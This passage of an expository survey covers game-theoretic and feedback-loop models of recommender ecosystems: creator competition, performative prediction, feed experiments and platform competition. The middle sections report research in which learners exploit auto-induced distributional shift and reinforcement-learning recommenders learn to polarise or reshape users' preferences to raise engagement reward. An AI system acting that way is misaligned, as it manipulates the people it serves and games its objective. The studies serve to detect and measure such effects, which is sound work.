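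The top-right entry is how much player 1's incentive to change $x$ shifts when $y$ changes, and the bottom-left entry is how much player 2's incentive shifts when $x$ changes. If the two are always equal, $A$ is zero and the game is a potential game. Learning then amounts to what Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, a follow-up paper, call gradient descent on an "implicit function". (With losses the players go downhill, so "climbing" here means descending.)

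At the other extreme $S$ is zero, as in a smooth version of the spam game with $\ell_1 = xy$ and $\ell_2 = -xy$. When both players learn by very small steps, the point $(x, y)$ circles the equilibrium at $(0, 0)$, and $x^2 + y^2$ never changes. Balduzzi and colleagues call such games Hamiltonian, after the branch of mechanics in which a frictionless system conserves its energy. A disturbance moves the pair to a different circle, where it stays, so the pair is not an optimising system even though each player is optimising the whole time. With larger steps the pair spirals outwards, because each step of size $\eta$ multiplies $x^2 + y^2$ by $1 + \eta^2$.

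Most games combine the two parts. Suppose that extreme tactics are expensive for both players, and add $x^2/2$ to one loss and $y^2/2$ to the other:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With small steps, the pair now spirals in to $(0, 0)$ and returns there after a push, even though this game has no exact potential. A potential is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for a group of learners to be an optimising system of a sort.

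Players in conflict can still climb a single function instead of cycling. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example $\ell_1 = x^2 + y^2$ and $\ell_2 = -(x^2 + y^2)$. One player's loss is exactly the other's gain, but the game has the potential $x^2 - y^2$. Neither player's best direction depends on what the other does, so they do not cycle. Cycling happens when one player's move changes the other's incentive in one direction, and the reply changes the first player's incentive in the opposite direction.

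A recommendation ecosystem probably contains a good deal of both climbing and cycling. Creators who spread out over topics resemble the climbing case, while spammers and moderators, or sellers of fake likes and the teams that detect them, resemble the cycling one. Measuring the balance on a real platform would require knowing how each participant's incentives change when any other participant changes their behaviour. Platform logs are of limited use for this because they record what people did, rather than what they would have gained by doing something else.

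### Which ranking rules give stable outcomes

Whether a stable outcome exists for creators depends partly on the recommender. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) models creators who each pick one item from a finite list and want it shown as often as possible. Each viewer gets a satisfaction between 0 and 1 from each item, and the platform decides which item, if any, to show each viewer.

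The obvious rule is to show each viewer the item that satisfies them most. Suppose two creators can both choose from the same three items:

| | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Viewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Item 1** | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Item 2** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Item 3** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

Item 2 beats item 1 by two viewers to one, item 3 beats item 2, and item 1 beats item 3. As in rock, paper, scissors, every choice loses to another, so one of the two creators always has a reason to switch. This happens even though neither creator is a spammer and the platform gives all viewers what they like best.

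Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz use a matrix of this form to prove that no rule that always shows an item can be both fair and stable. A rule is fair, in their sense, if it never shows a viewer an item worth 0 to them, gives equally satisfying items equal chances, decides for each viewer without regard to who else is using the app, and favours the most satisfying item over the rest. It is stable if every game under the rule has a Nash equilibrium in which no creator randomises. Always showing the top item is not stable, and neither is showing items with probability proportional to satisfaction. Picking at random among items with some value to the viewer is stable, but it gives the best item no advantage.

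Their solution is a rule that sometimes shows the viewer nothing. If a viewer would get 0.9 from one item and 0.5 from another, the rule considers both orders in which the items could arrive and averages what each adds to the viewer's best option. The better item adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so the platform shows it with probability 0.65. The other adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its probability is 0.25. The viewer sees neither with the remaining probability of 0.1. They call this rule the Shapley mediator because it uses Shapley's formula for dividing a joint gain, and they prove that it always gives the creators a potential function to climb.

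An app can easily leave an advertising slot empty now and then, but a short-video feed that showed a blank screen one time in ten would be harder to justify.

Stability does not guarantee good recommendations. In another of their examples, one creator chooses between two items while a rival's item is fixed. Under the top-item rule, the first item attracts two of the three viewers and the second only one, so the creator picks the first and the game is stable. The viewers' total satisfaction is 2.0, but it could have been 2.6.

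### When creators specialise

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) replaces the short list of items with a space of possible content. Each producer chooses a vector $p$, whose direction is its genre and whose length is its quality. The platform knows every user's vector $u$ and shows that user the content with the largest $u \cdot p$. A producer's profit is the number of users it wins minus a production cost of $\lVert p \rVert^{\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ means costs rise more steeply with quality.

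This model has no equilibrium in which producers all make fixed choices, because a producer tied with a rival can always win by raising quality slightly. But an equilibrium exists if producers randomise. Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret the randomness as variety among producers, and say that producers specialise if the equilibrium contains more than one genre.

For two equal groups of users whose tastes are at an angle $\theta$ to each other, and with ordinary Euclidean length, producers specialise exactly when $\beta$ exceeds

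$$\beta^* = \frac{2}{1 - \cos\theta}$$

If the tastes have nothing in common ($\theta = 90°$), the threshold is 2. At 60° it is 4, and it grows without limit as the groups become more alike. The 2 comes from comparing the cost of one video for both groups with the cost of two separate videos. A single video that gives both groups quality $q$ needs a vector of length $\sqrt{2}\,q$, which costs $2^{\beta/2} q^{\beta}$, while two videos, one for each group, cost $2q^{\beta}$. The single video costs more when $\beta$ is above 2. The number of producers does not affect the threshold, so adding producers would not by itself create variety.

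Specialists can make a profit because they face less competition within their genre, but profit falls to zero when every producer makes the same genre. That single genre maximises the *product* of the values that users get from it, so here too, competing producers maximise something that none of them is aiming for. Maximising this product is better for the worst-off users than maximising the potential in the three-creator example, because the product is zero if even one user gets nothing.

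### How much viewers lose

Economists use a separate measure, the *price of anarchy*, for how bad the outcome is for viewers. It is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium. In the three-creator example it is 23/18, or about 1.28.

*How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculates the price of anarchy for a platform that offers each user the $K$ most relevant items. The user picks the item that appeals most at that moment, based on its relevance and a random element such as mood. Creators earn in proportion to the enjoyment they provide, and welfare is the users' total enjoyment. Under these assumptions the price of anarchy is always below 2, so users get more than half of the best possible welfare. It also falls as the platform shows more items or as users' choices become more random. With only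 a little randomness, the upper limit is 1.84 for five items, and the highest value in simulated games with five creators was 1.42.

The proof assumes only that each creator learns well enough that, over a long period, no single fixed choice would have served that creator much better on average. The spammer and the engineers could meet this condition even if their choices kept cycling and never settled. An ecosystem can therefore serve its users tolerably well without reaching an end state, so a finding that users are fairly content would not show that the ecosystem is moving towards one.

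The result depends on what creators are paid for. Suppose a skilled creator can attract either 60 people who would barely enjoy the video (0.01 each) or 50 who would love it (1 each). If paid by enjoyment, the creator earns 0.6 from the first audience and 50 from the second, but if paid by view, the creator earns more from the first. Yao and colleagues prove that when creators compete for views, the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large if the platform shows one item at a time or users' choices have almost no randomness. They also note that the Shapley mediator's price of anarchy has no upper limit, so it guarantees stability but does not limit how much viewers can lose. They say platforms use both kinds of payment, and that payment by view is more common for new creators.

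### Changing the function that creators climb

A platform that dislikes what its creators collectively optimise can change how it pays them. In *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) first show a limit on how well the usual payment schemes can work. Their result covers any scheme that rewards relevance and whose total payout never falls when a creator's content becomes more relevant, including payment in proportion to views or engagement. Suppose there are 100 creators and 200 viewers, of whom 101 want the same popular topic and the other 99 each want something different. If all the creators cover the popular topic, each gets 1.01 viewers. Switching to a niche would bring exactly 1, so everybody stays with the popular topic and 99 viewers go unserved. In large games of this form, if viewers see $K$ items, welfare is at most about $K/(K+1)$ of the best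 possible, which is half for one item and 80% for four.

The remedy is to let the total payout fall when creators crowd together. A *backward rewarding mechanism* bases each creator's pay on its own relevance and that of the creators ranked below it. In the simplest version, for users who watch only the top item, the platform pays the top creator for its lead over the runner-up and pays the others nothing. Yao and colleagues prove that every such mechanism makes the creators' competition a potential game, and with the right settings, the potential function equals welfare.

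When all three creators are on topic A, the simplest version rewards none of them, because none has a lead. A creator who moves to B receives 5, which is exactly how many more viewers the group then serves. The potential is now the number of viewers served: 18 with all three on A, and 23 with two on A and one on B. The creators still climb one function together, but this time the platform chose it, and it is worth climbing.

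The two creators who remain on A earn nothing, even though 18 people watch them, and in real life they might well leave. Less harsh settings are possible when users pay attention to several items. The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that creators will reach the best outcome. That outcome is always an equilibrium, but in general other equilibria may exist, and creators who improve step by step may stop at a lower peak.

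Creators who know little about their audience can stop even sooner. In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) simulate five users, one in the centre of a space of tastes and four around the edge, and five creators who try small random changes and keep those that increase their reward. The best outcome, which is also an equilibrium, has one creator for each user. But two creators got stuck sharing the central user, and another stayed between two users at the edge, serving neither well. Halving the reward for serving the central user moved creators towards the neglected users.

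Yao and colleagues then tried a related method for three weeks on a large, unnamed short-video platform. The platform normally matched each user only with the 1% of new clips it predicted to be most relevant to them. The test raised this share for user groups whose satisfaction was lagging. Each arm of the test paired 3% of creators with 3% of users and kept them apart from everyone else, so the control group could not react to the test group. Likes per view rose by 1.13% and the number of topics watched per user rose by 0.71%.

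Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that creators made more content for niche groups. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. Daily activity among popular creators was 0.2% lower than in the control arm in the first week and 0.48% higher in the third, and they suggest that three weeks may have been too short for most creators to respond. The extra likes could have come largely from showing existing kinds of clips to different people.

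### Where real platforms depart from the models

All of these models assume that the platform knows how much each user would enjoy each item. Boutilier and colleagues object that real estimates are uncertain and become less reliable for content unlike anything the platform has shown before, and that users' preferences change, partly because of what the recommender shows them. The models also equate welfare with relevance or enjoyment, which in practice means likes or watch time. A click on a clickbait title would count as a gain for the viewer even if they regretted it.

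The models also simplify the creators. Each one makes a single item for a single platform, so nobody can take a clip to a rival app. Real creators have skills and interests that limit what they can switch to, and they may give up. Suppose each of the three creators needs at least 7 viewers to carry on. With all three on topic A, they get 6 each, so one quits. The other two now have 9 each and even less reason to try topic B. The group still serves 18 people, but it has lost the creator most likely to serve the other five viewers.

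Perhaps the most serious difference is that the models keep the ranking and payment rules fixed until the creators have adapted, while real platforms often change their weights. If the platform in the three-creator example starts to count each viewer of topic B as one and a half, B is worth 7.5 and one creator moves there. If it drops the bonus a month later, that creator goes back to A. An outsider who saw only the videos might mistake this for cycling, like that of the spammer and the engineers, when the creators were climbing throughout and the platform kept changing the function. To tell the two apart, the outsider would need to know when the weights changed and whether the creators settle down between changes.

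## Users as part of the loop: how recommenders change what they measure

In the example with three creators, 18 viewers always want topic A and 5 always want topic B, but real audiences are less fixed. Once every creator has moved to topic A, some of the five viewers who wanted B will leave the app. Others will watch A because it is there, and may come to like it. The platform then trains its models on logs in which hardly anyone watches B. The models correctly predict little demand for B, which the shortage of B videos helped to cause.

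Even without creators or rival platforms, a single recommender and its users form a feedback system, because each ranking helps produce the data used for the next round of training.

### Predictions that influence their own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

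Ordinary machine learning looks for the model that makes the smallest average error on a fixed distribution of data. Here the data depend on the model. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's error on an example $z$. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data it helps to produce:

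$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Companies rarely minimise this directly, because they don't know how people would react to every possible model. They retrain on recent data instead, which amounts to the rule

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \underset{\varphi}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})}\, \ell(z;\varphi)$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the model now in use, and $\varphi$ is any model that could replace it. A model is *performatively stable* if this rule returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Stable and optimal models are generally different, as Perdomo and colleagues illustrate with the example of a biased coin.

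Suppose an app shows football clips to two equally large groups, keen viewers and reluctant viewers. Without the app's influence, keen viewers click on 70% of the clips and reluctant viewers on 30%. The model predicts a click rate of $0.5 + \theta$ for the keen group and $0.5 - \theta$ for the reluctant one. Predictions that are further apart push the true rates further apart, to $0.5 \pm (0.2 + 0.2\,\theta)$. The table shows the keen group under three models, with error measured as the average squared difference between the prediction and what each viewer does (1 for a click, 0 for none).

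| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted clicks | Actual clicks | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from before the app | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining takes $\theta$ from 0.20 to 0.24, then 0.248, and so on towards 0.25. At that point the predictions match the click rates exactly, and an engineer who checked only their accuracy would find nothing wrong. Yet the app has moved the groups' click rates from 70% and 30% to 75% and 25%. The optimal model moves them further apart. It overstates the difference between the groups, but has a lower error because people who nearly always or hardly ever click are easier to predict.

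This app and its viewers are an optimising system by Flint's definition. If a faulty update sets $\theta$ to 0.5, successive rounds of retraining move it towards 0.25, through 0.3, 0.26 and 0.252. Nobody chose 0.25 as a target, and it can't be worked out from the code or the viewers' original tastes alone, because it depends on both.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if people react mildly enough. They measure this reaction by the *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$, which limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The error function also has to be smooth and curve upwards strongly enough to have a clear minimum. Retraining converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\beta$ measures the smoothness and $\gamma$ the curvature. Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable model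 by at least a fixed proportion.

Without such a condition there may be no stable model. For example, an app might forecast how crowded a beach will be, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). Everyone stays away if the forecast is 0.5 or higher, and everyone comes if it is lower. If the app retrains only on the previous day's crowd, its forecasts will alternate between 1 and 0 forever and be wrong each time.

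Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this by considering a series of models instead of one. They assume a *no-regret* learner, which means that over a long period no single fixed model would have done much better, on average, on the data that actually arrived. They prove that a random choice among all the models such a learner has used is stable, however people respond. For example, if the beach app retrains on its full history, its forecasts settle close to a half, and no fixed forecast would have done much better, even though the beach still alternates between empty and full.

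Farina and Perdomo conclude that this helps to explain why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback. The guarantee is limited, because it covers only whether the learner has reason to change its model, not how far users have moved. They extend it to cases where behaviour depends on everything people have seen before, as it does on a music app. In those cases the data need not converge, so a listener's taste could drift for years while the learner still satisfied the condition.

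Stability also does not imply a good result. Farina and Perdomo point to earlier work with extreme cases in which the stable solution has the highest performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. A recommender's accuracy therefore does not show whether it has modelled its users well or made them easier to predict.

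### Several learners and one population

Instagram, TikTok and X share many users, so each company trains on behaviour that the others have influenced. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) models this by letting each learner's data depend on every learner's model, and distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each learner has the best model for its current data, taken as fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, each learner's model is the best choice even after accounting for how that model changes the data. Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining leads to a performatively stable equilibrium, because each round fits the model to existing data without accounting for how the new model will change them.

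Convergence becomes harder to guarantee as learners join. If $\rho_i = \beta_i \varepsilon_i / \gamma_i$ measures how strongly the data of learner $i$ react, the condition in Narang and colleagues' work is

$$\sqrt{\rho_1^2 + \rho_2^2 + \cdots + \rho_n^2} < 1$$

With $\rho_i = 0.3$ for everyone, the condition holds when there are eleven learners but fails when there are twelve. The system may still be stable with twelve, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

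*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) shows that instability can occur. In its model, several learners predict the same outcome, and each has some influence over it. The learners have a potential function with a single lowest point, which is both stable and optimal, and they reach it if they adjust slowly enough. But for any fixed speed of learning, enough combined influence makes the system chaotic in a precise mathematical sense: some histories repeatedly come close together and then separate again. Adding learners can be enough to cause this, even if none of the existing ones changes its method. The learners can overshoot the lowest point, much like the two creators who keep switching topics in the same week.

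Much of this may not carry over to feeds. In Piliouras and Yu's model, each prediction pushes the outcome the opposite way, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers off a road. Recommendations probably more often push behaviour towards the prediction, since an app that predicts someone will like football will show them more of it.

### How selection can favour changing users

The learners described so far have changed people only as a side effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ask when a learner will exploit such changes to improve its score. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for when an algorithm changes its own inputs. A news recommender can do this by changing what its readers are interested in, or by driving some readers away so that a more predictable audience remains.

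Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a learner would not learn to act on it, even with plenty of training. A recommender that learns only from whether the current user clicks gains nothing in training from making that user more predictable next month. Its designers may therefore believe that it has no tendency to change people, when a different training method could bring that tendency out.

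One such method is *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best fifth, makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate, and resumes training. Each copy still learns only from immediate results. But if one happens to have made its environment easier, it will score well at the next comparison, and the method will duplicate it.

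Krueger and colleagues built simple tests for this effect. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its own future self. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds a full point in the next round, so an agent that maximises only its score in the present round should never cooperate. Agents with ordinary training almost never did, but many did under the same scoring rule when they were trained with population-based training and a large population.

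Cooperation can also arise without the outer step. Q-learning, a standard method, still cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs when it was set to ignore the future and there was no selection among copies. An agent that is cooperating now was usually cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation coincides with high rewards, and the method can treat this correlation as causal. Setting a learner to ignore the future may therefore not be enough to prevent cooperation.

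They then simulated a news site. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers became more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically a single type of reader. Below 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so only fairly capable learners exploited their influence on readers.

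Krueger and colleagues built some shift into the rules of this simulation, but they found that selection among learners can increase it. As a remedy, they tried rotating the learners among separate environments so that none would benefit from changes it had made. Rotation worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

A platform's A/B tests select among versions of its recommender, much as an outer training loop would, though companies compare far fewer versions and people review the results. If a company runs two rankings for eight weeks and keeps the one with more return visits in the final week, it may keep the one that did more to form a habit, even though neither model had that objective and no engineer intended it. A recommendation system can therefore become good at changing users without any component that plans to change them.

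### Recommenders that plan ahead

When a recommender's objective covers the long term, its incentive to change users is no longer hidden. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system to choose actions that maximise reward over many steps. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) report that large platforms including Facebook have begun to use it. They describe *user tampering* as a recommender manipulating users' opinions or preferences as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement.

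The argument uses a causal diagram. Two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The platform has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A correct diagram therefore needs to include the students' hidden interests as well as their clicks. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to those interests, since reading an article can change them. A recommendation policy can then gain future clicks by changing a user's interests as well as by learning what they already are.

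Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this on simulated users and political content. A Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, then succeeded more reliably with content that suited their new views. The simulation was far smaller than any real platform. It also assumed a known cause of opinion change, which made it possible to polarise users, but the recommender learned that polarising them increased its reward.

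In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to predict, before a company releases a new recommender, how it would change people's preferences. They do this by training a model on past interactions. Because preferences change anyway, they propose comparing the predicted changes with "natural shifts", the changes that would occur if recommendations were random.

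If $x_t$ is the item a user chooses at time $t$, $u_t$ the user's preferences under the recommender and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences the same user would have had under the baseline, the measured shift is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}} \,\right]$$

A clip adds 0.5 to the total if it is worth 0.9 to the user today but only 0.4 to the person that user would otherwise have become. Carroll and colleagues treat a large total as a reason to investigate. It does not prove manipulation, because someone who discovers a love of opera through an app would also score highly.

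In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a long-term reinforcement-learning recommender drove preferences towards one spot, while preferences drifted the other way under random recommendations. A short-sighted recommender, which considered only the next click, pushed users in the same direction as the long-term one but less strongly, so the shift did not require planning. On the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a version with a penalty for shifting preferences.

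### Feed experiments and audits

The results above come from mathematics and simulated users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Field studies have mostly been narrower, measuring what people see and how their political attitudes change over days or weeks.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in early 2023. For about 800 users, they compared tweets from the top of the personalised timeline with those that a chronological timeline would have shown. Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm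 selected, which counts against the idea that engagement measures what people want. But more than half of the political tweets in the chronological timeline also expressed anger, even though no ranking algorithm had selected them.

Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta on a larger experiment, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023). They replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 US election. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time in the apps. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes, including polarisation, did not change detectably. In a companion experiment,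 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources on Facebook by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect when they targeted hostile posts specifically. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), they used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US campaign, without needing X's cooperation. Moving posts with partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed made people's feelings towards the opposing party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made those feelings about two points colder.

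These results are compatible. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out, while Piccardi and colleagues changed only one thing. Two points is also a small effect, and ten days is too short to tell whether it would grow or fade.

The most informative study of the loop is *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), in which Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

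All these experiments change the feeds of a small share of users and leave the rest of the platform unchanged. In the Meta experiment, someone with a chronological feed still read posts by people who had learned to write for the algorithmic one. This is a version of the control-group problem that Pappalardo and colleagues describe, and it means the experiments cannot show what would happen if everybody's feed changed and creators adapted.

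### What happens to individuals and what happens to everyone

Simulations can change conditions for the whole population at once. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated two years of online shopping, starting from the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people across 1,561 product categories. They tested seven recommenders, retraining them regularly on the simulated purchases, and varied how often shoppers followed a recommendation, from never to always.

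As shoppers relied more on recommendations, each person's purchases became more varied, while for most recommenders the population's purchases as a whole became more concentrated. Both can happen at once. Suppose a shop has three customers, one who buys only tea, one who buys only coffee and one who buys only cocoa. If a recommender persuades them all to buy half tea and half coffee, each customer buys two products instead of one, but nobody buys cocoa any more, so the shop's sales are concentrated in two products instead of three.

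The size of the effect depended heavily on the recommender. LightGCN ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories, and when shoppers always followed it, the average overlap between two people's purchases rose by up to 110%. NeuMF reduced the overlap by up to 33% and left collective variety about the same as it would have been without recommendations. NeuMF was also the most accurate of the seven recommenders, so accuracy and variety did not conflict in its case.

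The simulation omits prices and brand loyalty, and shopping differs from scrolling through a feed. But Barlacchi and colleagues note that their main finding agrees with Lee and Hosanagar's controlled experiment on a real shopping site, in which recommendations made individuals' purchases more diverse but collective purchases less diverse.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg built a minimal social network with no engagement-trained ranking model. Its users were language models with political profiles, and they could post, repost and follow one another. Partisan echo chambers still formed, a small elite gained most of the influence, and polarised voices got extra attention. Six remedies, including a chronological feed, brought modest improvements at best and made some problems worse.

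Reposting and following can apparently produce these patterns without sophisticated ranking, because a repost shows a message to new people, some of whom then follow its author. But language models may exaggerate partisan behaviour learned from descriptions of social media. The simulation is better evidence that these patterns *can* arise without a ranking algorithm than that they arise this way on X or Facebook.

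### Algorithm, users or interaction

The football example shows why it can be impossible to divide the responsibility into shares. Write $\mu$ for the original difference in taste (0.2) and $\varepsilon$ for the viewers' responsiveness to the app (also 0.2). Retraining increases the difference by

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon} - \mu = \frac{\mu\,\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} = 0.05$$

This is zero if the groups start with the same tastes or if the app cannot influence them. The 0.05 can't be split into a percentage from the app and a percentage from the initial difference in tastes, just as a rectangle's area can't be split between its width and its height.

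Some outcomes are easier to attribute to the algorithm or to its users. Ranking clearly affects what people see, since Milli and colleagues found a difference between two timelines for the same users at the same time. Barlacchi and colleagues' comparison also isolates the algorithm's effect, because different recommenders produced opposite trends from the same shoppers and purchase history. Larooij and Törnberg's results suggest that users would produce some concentration and polarisation under any ranking. The evidence that ranking greatly changes political attitudes is much weaker, at least over a few months, and the strong preference changes in the simulations have not been measured on a real platform.

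The X experiment is a reason for caution in judging whether the ecosystem optimises. The football model recovers from a disturbance because its viewers respond only to the current version of the app, but real users have memories, subscriptions and lists of accounts they follow. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm off, opinions did not return to their previous level, more like the satellite that stays in its new orbit after a push.

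## Competition between platforms and what happens when one is removed

Users who dislike one feed can switch to another. If enough of them do, competition might align the whole ecosystem with what users want without anyone planning it, because companies that serve users badly would lose them. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022) note in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* that economists have proved a result of this kind for firms that sell identical products. Feeds are a harder case because the quality of a recommendation depends partly on how many other people use the same app.

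### Two platforms that learn from their users

In the model, each of two platforms runs a *bandit algorithm*, which repeatedly picks one of several options whose value it doesn't know, records how much the user enjoyed it, and adjusts its later picks. The platforms commit to their algorithms, and then each of $N$ users picks a platform and stays there. A platform's utility is its number of users, and a user's utility is their total enjoyment over time. All users enjoy the same things, so each user's data improve the recommendations for the rest.

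Let $R_A(n)$ be the utility that each user gets when $n$ users share algorithm $A$. If there is only one user, competition works perfectly, and that user gets the best that any algorithm could offer. With many users and separate data, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the quality in equilibrium always satisfies

$$\max_A R_A(1) \;\le\; \text{quality} \;\le\; \max_A R_A(N)$$

and that every value in this range occurs in some equilibrium.

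Suppose 1,000 people use an app with a mediocre algorithm that gives each of them 60 units of enjoyment. A rival's better algorithm would give them 90 each if they all moved, but only 55 to a lone user, because it would have so little data. Nobody gains by moving alone. If 55 is the most that any algorithm can give a lone user, enjoyment of the established app could fall almost to 55 before anyone had a reason to leave. Everybody using the better app is also an equilibrium, so the theory does not predict which of these outcomes a market will reach.

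Competition therefore guarantees a minimum in this model, but the minimum may be far below what is possible. A range of 55 to 90 is a loose target for an optimising system.

Some policy reports have proposed that platforms share data, which would remove the established app's advantage. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that quality can still fall short, because users prefer to let others do the experimenting. In a simplified example, 100 people watch a familiar kind of clip worth 5 to each of them. A new kind is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0, and if one person tries it today, everybody will know its value tomorrow. That person loses 2 on average, but the 100 people gain an average of 0.5 each tomorrow, or 50 in total. The group benefits from the trial, but any single user is better off on a platform that leaves it to somebody else, so a platform that experiments as much as it should will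 lose users to one that experiments less.

In the model, users judge a platform by everything it will give them over time, which is a generous assumption. If they cared only about the next recommendation, both platforms would learn greedily, always showing whatever looked best so far. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that competition would then align perfectly with what users choose but leave them worse off in the long run.

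Rivalry may also restrain platforms that try to change people. *Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) studies a recommender that tries to increase the share of people with a particular preference, and finds that its best policy sometimes shows users what they like less. Suppose a party's lukewarm supporters like half of its posts and a fifth of its opponents' posts, and that they move towards a side when they like its post and away when they dislike it. The party's own posts then strengthen their support half the time, but the opponents' posts do so four times in five. With two competing recommenders, the paper describes a trade-off between shaping opinion and staying popular, though its results on this are preliminary.

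### When software compares the platforms for the user

A user who could consult every platform at once could try one without leaving another. Two papers from 2026 study markets in which each user has a *user agent*, a program that sends the user's request to several platforms and ranks what they offer.

Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, built such a market from Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and sports goods. Language models filled every role. For each simulated shopping request, the researchers set aside one product that the real customer had bought and rated highly, which they called the target. Six platforms each offered one product with a written explanation, the user agent shortlisted three, and the simulated customer bought one or none. For comparison, the researchers ran the same requests with a customer who entered one platform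 at random and saw three of its products.

With the user agent, the target was among the candidates in nearly nine tenths of cases, against about a fifth on a single platform, and customers bought it 4.2 to 4.8 times as often. The simulation's rules produce most of the difference, so the result is not a strong argument for shopping around. Each product had only a 10% chance of being copied to each platform besides its own, so a customer who entered one platform at random usually could not find the target there. Hong and colleagues calculate that their rules for placing the target would by themselves make it available in 20% of cases on a single platform and 87% with the user agent.

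Adding still more platforms had the opposite effect on purchases. When the number rose from 6 to 24, the target was 8 percentage points more likely to be among the candidates but 13 points less likely to be bought, because more products competed for the same three shortlist places. Lengthening the shortlist from one place to six raised the target's chance of being listed by about 38 points, but its chance of being bought by only about 2.

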